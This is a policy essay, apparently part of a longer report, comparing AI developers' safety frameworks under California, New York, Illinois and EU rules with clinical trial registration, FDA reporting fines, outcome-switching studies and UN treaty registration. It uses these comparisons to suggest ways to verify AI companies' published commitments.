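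California also leaves outside verification mostly to the developer, which must explain how it uses outside assessors and how involved they were with each model. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to assess large developers. Illinois goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have quickly found out whether the company had assigned the missing tiers privately. But an auditor who checks only whether a developer follows its framework cannot object that the framework is too weak.

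Signatories to the EU code must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a suitable evaluator. They also report to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties, and it can test a model itself. The Commission therefore has better evidence than an attorney general who starts from a system card does. The public may see less, however, because the code requires developers to publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only where necessary.

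New York, like California, leaves developers largely free to weaken their frameworks if they publish and justify the changes. An annual audit in Illinois would not by itself prevent this, since a developer could change its framework shortly before the audit. In the EU, signatories record each change and the reasons for it, and give the AI Office the new text within five business days. They can revise their own tiers, but the AI Act still requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that followed the procedure when deleting its safeguards might still break the law.

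The fines differ even more. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Companies that have not signed the code can meet their duties by other means, so the code's detailed requirements do not bind them in the same way.

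### Whether companies should write the rules

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, has argued for leaving the content of safety frameworks to companies. The main reason to do so is that nobody yet knows which tests and safeguards work best. Developers know their own models best, and they can change a test in weeks, while a legislature might take years. Anthropic's experience supports this approach, because a law requiring the company's original three-month testing interval would have kept a poor rule in place.

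If companies can write different frameworks, regulators can compare them before settling on a standard. A modest law may also be easier to pass. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill by Wiener, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Supporters can reasonably say that an enforceable duty to follow a published plan is better than a strict standard that never becomes law.

One objection to this design is that it rewards vague writing, because the attorney general can more easily prove that a developer exceeded a numerical limit than that it failed to consider test results carefully. Anthropic's separate compliance document suggests that companies notice this incentive. OpenAI's risk tiers are evidence against the objection, because the company made a precise promise about loss of control in a binding document. But it may have made that promise because of the EU's minimum content requirements,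 and it apparently did not keep it.

A fixed rule can become outdated, as Ball's side argues, which is mostly a reason to keep particular thresholds out of the law. Legislators could let companies set the thresholds but require them to name the test for each one in their frameworks, state who interprets an unclear result and commit to publishing the outcome. California could have required this without knowing how dangerous a model has to be before its developer should stop. Such a requirement would have prevented much of the dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI would have had to decide in advance how to measure autonomy and what to do if it could not.

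In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (July 2025), Senator Scott Wiener described SB 53's disclosure requirements as following a "trust, but verify" approach. The law protects whistleblowers but requires no audit, so it relies more on trust than on verification. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Obvious additions would be annual audits, like those in Illinois, and a notice period before a developer can weaken its framework.

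## What clinical trial registries show about deadlines and penalties

California's AI safety law is too new to show whether fines make developers follow their own frameworks, but clinical trials offer a longer record. In 2005, the leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance. Since 2007, American law has allowed fines for failing to report trial results.

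### Hidden trials and convenient outcomes

Researchers can mislead readers about a clinical trial without falsifying data. They can leave a disappointing trial unpublished, or measure many outcomes and emphasise whichever looks best.

The antidepressant paroxetine is the best-known case of hidden trial results. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) reports that GlaxoSmithKline paid $2.5 million in 2004 to settle a lawsuit over suppressed evidence that the drug increased suicidal thoughts in children. The results also showed no benefit for adolescents, according to The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*.

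Choosing which outcome to report after seeing the results is harder to notice. Suppose a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to work on any one outcome, and researchers measure twenty unrelated outcomes. The chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If they have to name one outcome beforehand, the chance stays at 5 per cent. A company can be similarly selective by timestamping ten private drafts and later revealing the most convenient one.

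### An entry on ClinicalTrials.gov

The US National Library of Medicine runs ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. Each trial has a permanent number and an entry that gives its purpose, design, locations and rules on who can take part. Researchers also list a primary outcome, which is the main thing they will measure, along with secondary outcomes and when they will measure each one.

Researchers can edit an entry, but the registry keeps the earlier versions with their dates. If a team registers deaths within a year as its primary outcome in January and changes this to hospital admissions in June, anyone can still read the January version. The change may be reasonable, but readers can see it and ask about it. The team cannot remove the January version the way a company can remove an old policy from its website.

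Many trials also have to post results, generally within a year of the last measurement for the primary outcome. The results are posted as tables showing how many people took part and dropped out, the outcomes, and any harmful effects (Gottfried, 2026, *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial*). The requirement covers most trials of regulated drugs and devices with a link to the United States, but not the earliest safety tests of a drug or small feasibility studies of a device.

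### What the journals achieved

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, announced that its member journals would publish trials started after 1 July 2005 only if researchers had registered them before enrolling the first patient. Researchers with trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register them.

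Zarin, Tse and Ide, who worked on ClinicalTrials.gov, reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the registry grew by 73 per cent between May and October 2005, from 13,153 trials to 22,714. Part of this was a backlog of trials already under way, but growth continued. Kirillova (2012), in *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*, counted 118,602 trials by the start of 2012, although by then the law also required many researchers to register.

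A 1997 law had already required registration of trials for serious or life-threatening diseases, but Sim and Detmer describe compliance with such laws as incomplete. The journals probably succeeded because academic careers depend on publication. Registering a trial is also free and reveals no results. Editors could ask for the registration number when researchers submitted a manuscript, so they did not have to search for offenders.

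Journals did not always enforce the condition that trials be registered in advance. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 698 of them in advance, but journals published articles on 750, so at least 52 trials were published without advance registration.

Registering a trial also did not make researchers post its results. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020, 1,468 trials, about nine in ten of those due, had no results in the registry more than 13 months after completion. Journals demanded registration, but by the study's count, American law required results from only four of these trials. The universities may have published some of the missing results as articles.

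### What the deadline and the fines achieved

The 2007 law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day for missing results. Enforcement had to wait for detailed rules. The government announced them in September 2016, and they took effect in January 2017. According to Scientific American's *US Toughens Rules for Clinical-Trial Transparency*, the rules also covered trials with unsuccessful results.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre tested compliance in a 2020 *Lancet* study of 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors (the companies, universities or other organisations responsible for the trials) had reported results within the year allowed for 1,722 trials (40.9 per cent). Including late reports, the total was 2,686 (63.8 per cent). The median time to report was 424 days, 59 more than the law allows, and companies did better than universities.

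The newest figures are from April 2026, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, said that 29.6 per cent of trials highly likely to be legally required to report results had none in the registry. TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial reporting, says in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* that an independent tracking tool put the share at 21.5 per cent.

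| Source | On time | Reported at all |
|---|---|---|
| DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, to September 2019 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| FDA, April 2026 | Not given | 70.4% |
| Independent tracker, 2026 | Not given | 78.5% |

Reporting seems to have improved, although sponsors have also had more time to post old results. Late posting remains a problem even for approved drugs. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that results took more than a year to post on average.

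The FDA has never fined anyone for failing to report trial results. It first sends a "pre-notice" inviting the sponsor to correct the problem, then reviews the trial again. If it finds a violation, it can send a formal notice of noncompliance, and fines become possible only if the sponsor does not act within 30 days. A sponsor can be years late without owing anything if the FDA has not sent a formal notice.

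In July 2026, the table on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight notices, the earliest from April 2021, and no fines. The agency sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). It had previously written to Duchesnay about apparently missing results from a trial of a nausea drug in pregnant adolescents.

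A sponsor deciding whether to comply has to consider how likely a fine is as well as how large it could be. A sponsor that ignored a formal notice for 130 days could be fined $10,000 for each of the last 100 days, or $1 million in total. None of the ten letters has led to a fine. If all of them had led to fines of that size, the average across the roughly 3,000 trials that the FDA believed were missing results in 2026 would be about $3,300 per trial, which could easily be less than the cost of preparing the results.

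TranspariMED blames the small number of notices partly on bad drafting. FDA staff have to search each trial's files to establish whether the law covers it. This also helps explain why the two estimates of missing results differ. The independent tracker exists because the FDA does not publicly track compliance, as its home page, Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, explains.

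The few formal notices the FDA sent seem to have worked. UAEM, a campaign group that petitioned the agency to impose fines, calls them "highly successful in yielding compliance". This suggests that the threat is strong enough but reaches too few sponsors.

On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers to report trial results. Sensible Medicine's *The FDA has an invisible clinical trials problem* reports that similar emails from Europe's drug regulator increased reporting substantially, although it had no legal power to enforce reporting. Many sponsors apparently did not know they had to report or had lost track of it. That would also explain why universities, which have less reason to hide a failed drug, do worse at reporting than companies. TranspariMED expects the American reminders to bring in hundreds of results. Christopher Morten, a law professor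 who led UAEM's petition, worried that the effort would be "more symbolic than substantive".

A deadline can also prompt organisations to file documents with little or no information in them. An analysis of Europe's newer trial database found that sponsors posted results on time for 49.6 per cent of trials but complete results for only 42 per cent, according to Pharmvestnik's *В Европе результаты половины КИ публикуют с нарушением правил раскрытия информации*, a Russian trade article relaying the news site STAT. Some sponsors had uploaded blank documents or notes saying they were still processing the data. xAI similarly met the Seoul deadline with a draft full of placeholders.

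These cases do not show that withholding a benefit works and fining fails. The journals required a short form, while the 2007 law requires results that take work to prepare and may embarrass the sponsor. The 1997 law is a fairer comparison because it also required registration. The journals seem to have achieved much more than that law did, but it covered fewer diseases.

Withholding a benefit, like fining, can fail because an agency has to decide to act against a particular institution. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, can refuse grants to institutions that do not report their trial results. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that NIH had kept funding new research by parties that had not reported theirs. The journals' condition had an advantage over the powers of NIH and the FDA because editors applied it,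 however imperfectly, whenever somebody submitted a trial.

### Fewer successes after 2000

If researchers used to choose their outcomes after seeing the data, registration should make successful trials rarer. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked for this effect in the large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a part of NIH, funded between 1970 and 2012. They checked whether each trial found a statistically significant benefit on its primary outcome.

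| Published | Trials | Benefit | No clear effect | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2000, none registered before publication | 30 | 17 (57%) | 12 | 1 |
| 2000 or later, all registered before publication | 25 | 2 (8%) | 22 | 1 |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, almost half could have reported a success, not far below the earlier rate.

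Kaplan and Irvin ruled out tougher comparisons as the cause of the change, since about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. Unpublished failures are also an unlikely cause, because researchers published nearly all trials of this size.

But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute also became directly involved in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials. All of the later trials and none of the earlier ones were in the registry before publication, so there is no unregistered group from the later period to compare. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show a causal effect.

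The timing also complicates the comparison, because 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when the registry did not yet exist. Their researchers could not have registered there in advance. Two of those trials were published in 2000. Registering before publication could still have stopped researchers from switching outcomes at the last moment, but it is a weaker safeguard than registering before the first patient enrolls.

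Roughly half of the earlier trials measured outcomes that are easier to improve than survival, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, but few of the later trials did. This difference probably explains little of the fall, because about half of the earlier trials that counted deaths, strokes or similar events also found a benefit.

The 8 per cent figure may also be unusually low. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 very large trials, or 28 per cent, favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Registration probably reduced the number of doubtful successes, but these 55 trials cannot show by how much.

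### Checking published outcomes against the registry

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested more directly whether researchers kept to their registered plans. They examined all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, they found the outcomes the researchers had specified before starting, using a published protocol if there was one and otherwise the dated versions of the registry entry. They then searched the article for each outcome.

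The researchers correctly reported 76 per cent of their primary outcomes and 55 per cent of their secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without disclosing them. Changing an outcome did not count as an error if the article disclosed the change. This rule followed CONSORT, reporting guidelines that all five journals were listed as endorsing.

Goldacre and colleagues found discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials and sent the journals a letter about each of those 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters.

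| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, as online comments |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |

Some editors rejected the standard itself. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, and that interested readers could compare the documents for themselves. That comparison had taken Goldacre and colleagues one to seven hours per trial. *JAMA* said that inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for the people who oversee registries. It also said that papers lacked space for every planned outcome, although they had included unplanned ones.

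The *Annals* editors made a better argument, writing that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor choices and that specifying them in advance "is not an altar at which to worship". AI companies defend revisions to their safety frameworks on similar grounds. But CONSORT already allows researchers to change an outcome if they disclose and explain the change, so the argument does not excuse unannounced changes.

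The editors also made mistakes when they disputed details. In a hepatitis C trial, the researchers had planned to test for the virus four weeks after treatment ended. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* insisted that the article included this result, but the result they pointed to came from a test in the fourth week of treatment. Goldacre and colleagues published all their coding sheets so that anyone could check them, and acknowledged two errors among 756 discrepancies.

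COMPare shows that the journals' condition got trials registered but did not ensure that authors followed their registry entries. An editor can check a registration number in seconds, but comparing the reported outcomes with the registered ones takes hours and may offend an author whose article the journal wants. A registry of AI commitments would face the same problem if a customer asked only whether a developer had a framework. COMPare covers five journals for six weeks and had no unregistered trials for comparison, so it does not show whether reporting would have been worse without the registry.

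### Treaties that states cannot invoke

The United Nations also enforces registration by withholding a benefit. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat, which publishes them. A party to an unregistered treaty cannot invoke it before any UN body, including the International Court of Justice. The aim was to discourage secret treaties.

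The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had a stricter rule, under which no treaty was binding until it was registered. Read literally, this let a state escape a treaty that nobody had registered. Under Article 102 of the UN Charter, an unregistered treaty remains binding, but the parties cannot use UN bodies to enforce it.

In practice the penalty is mild, because states can register late. In July 1991 Qatar took Bahrain to the International Court of Justice over disputed territory, relying on minutes that the two governments had signed the previous December. Qatar had registered the minutes only days before filing the case. In 1994 the court held that late registration does not affect an agreement's validity, and treated the minutes as binding. A state that expects no dispute therefore loses little by waiting to register.

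A direct copy of Article 102 would work badly for AI commitments. States want to invoke treaties against each other, but usually critics want to invoke an AI company's promise. If nobody could cite an unregistered promise, companies would gain by registering nothing. The rule would instead have to stop the company from relying on wording it had not registered before the event in dispute.

Under such a rule, a regulator in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would have ignored the explanation in the model's safety report and read only the framework OpenAI had registered beforehand. OpenAI could still have argued that the original wording supported its position.

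### Who could withhold a benefit from an AI developer

Governments could refuse to buy AI systems from a developer that did not register its safety tests and thresholds before releasing a model. This would resemble the journals' rule, since a procurement officer could check for an entry whenever a company bid for a contract. But government sales are only part of a large developer's business, and a government that badly wants a particular model may waive the condition.

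Cloud platforms could do more, because they decide which models their business customers can easily reach. For example, a platform that required developers to meet their own registered limits could have declined to list Grok Code Fast 1 after comparing its dishonesty score with xAI's limit. But Microsoft and Google also develop AI. A developer they excluded could accuse them of using safety as an excuse to harm a competitor, and they would lose sales if another platform listed the model.

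The medical journals were in a stronger position because they announced their condition for publication together, so a researcher could not avoid it by submitting to *JAMA* instead of *The Lancet*. AI developers also don't need an academic journal, since they can announce a model on their own websites and sell it the same day.

Drug companies also need the FDA's approval before they can sell a new drug, while American developers generally need no licence to release a model. Even the FDA's influence may weaken after approval. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that many of the studies companies must complete after approval are late, but RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* describes research that found companies had completed such studies for nearly nine in ten drugs. Both can be true if companies finish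 most studies but finish many late. A safety test that arrives two years late may be worthless for an AI model already in use, so a buyer or platform should ask for the results before it grants access.

Trials are also easier to register than AI commitments. A trial has a clear start, a planned end and an outcome that researchers can define in a sentence. Developers keep changing their models after release, and many of their promises concern ongoing practices such as security, which have no final result. The comparison fits best where a developer promises to run a named test before releasing a model and not to release it if it scores above a stated level.

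AI commitments should be easier to police than clinical trials in one respect, because there are fewer companies to check. The FDA has thousands of overdue trials to examine, and the law makes it hard to tell which trials it covers. Only a few dozen companies have signed the joint AI commitments, and fewer still develop the most powerful models. If each check took the one to seven hours that Goldacre and colleagues needed per trial, a small team could compare every major model's system card with the developer's registered plan within days of the model's release.
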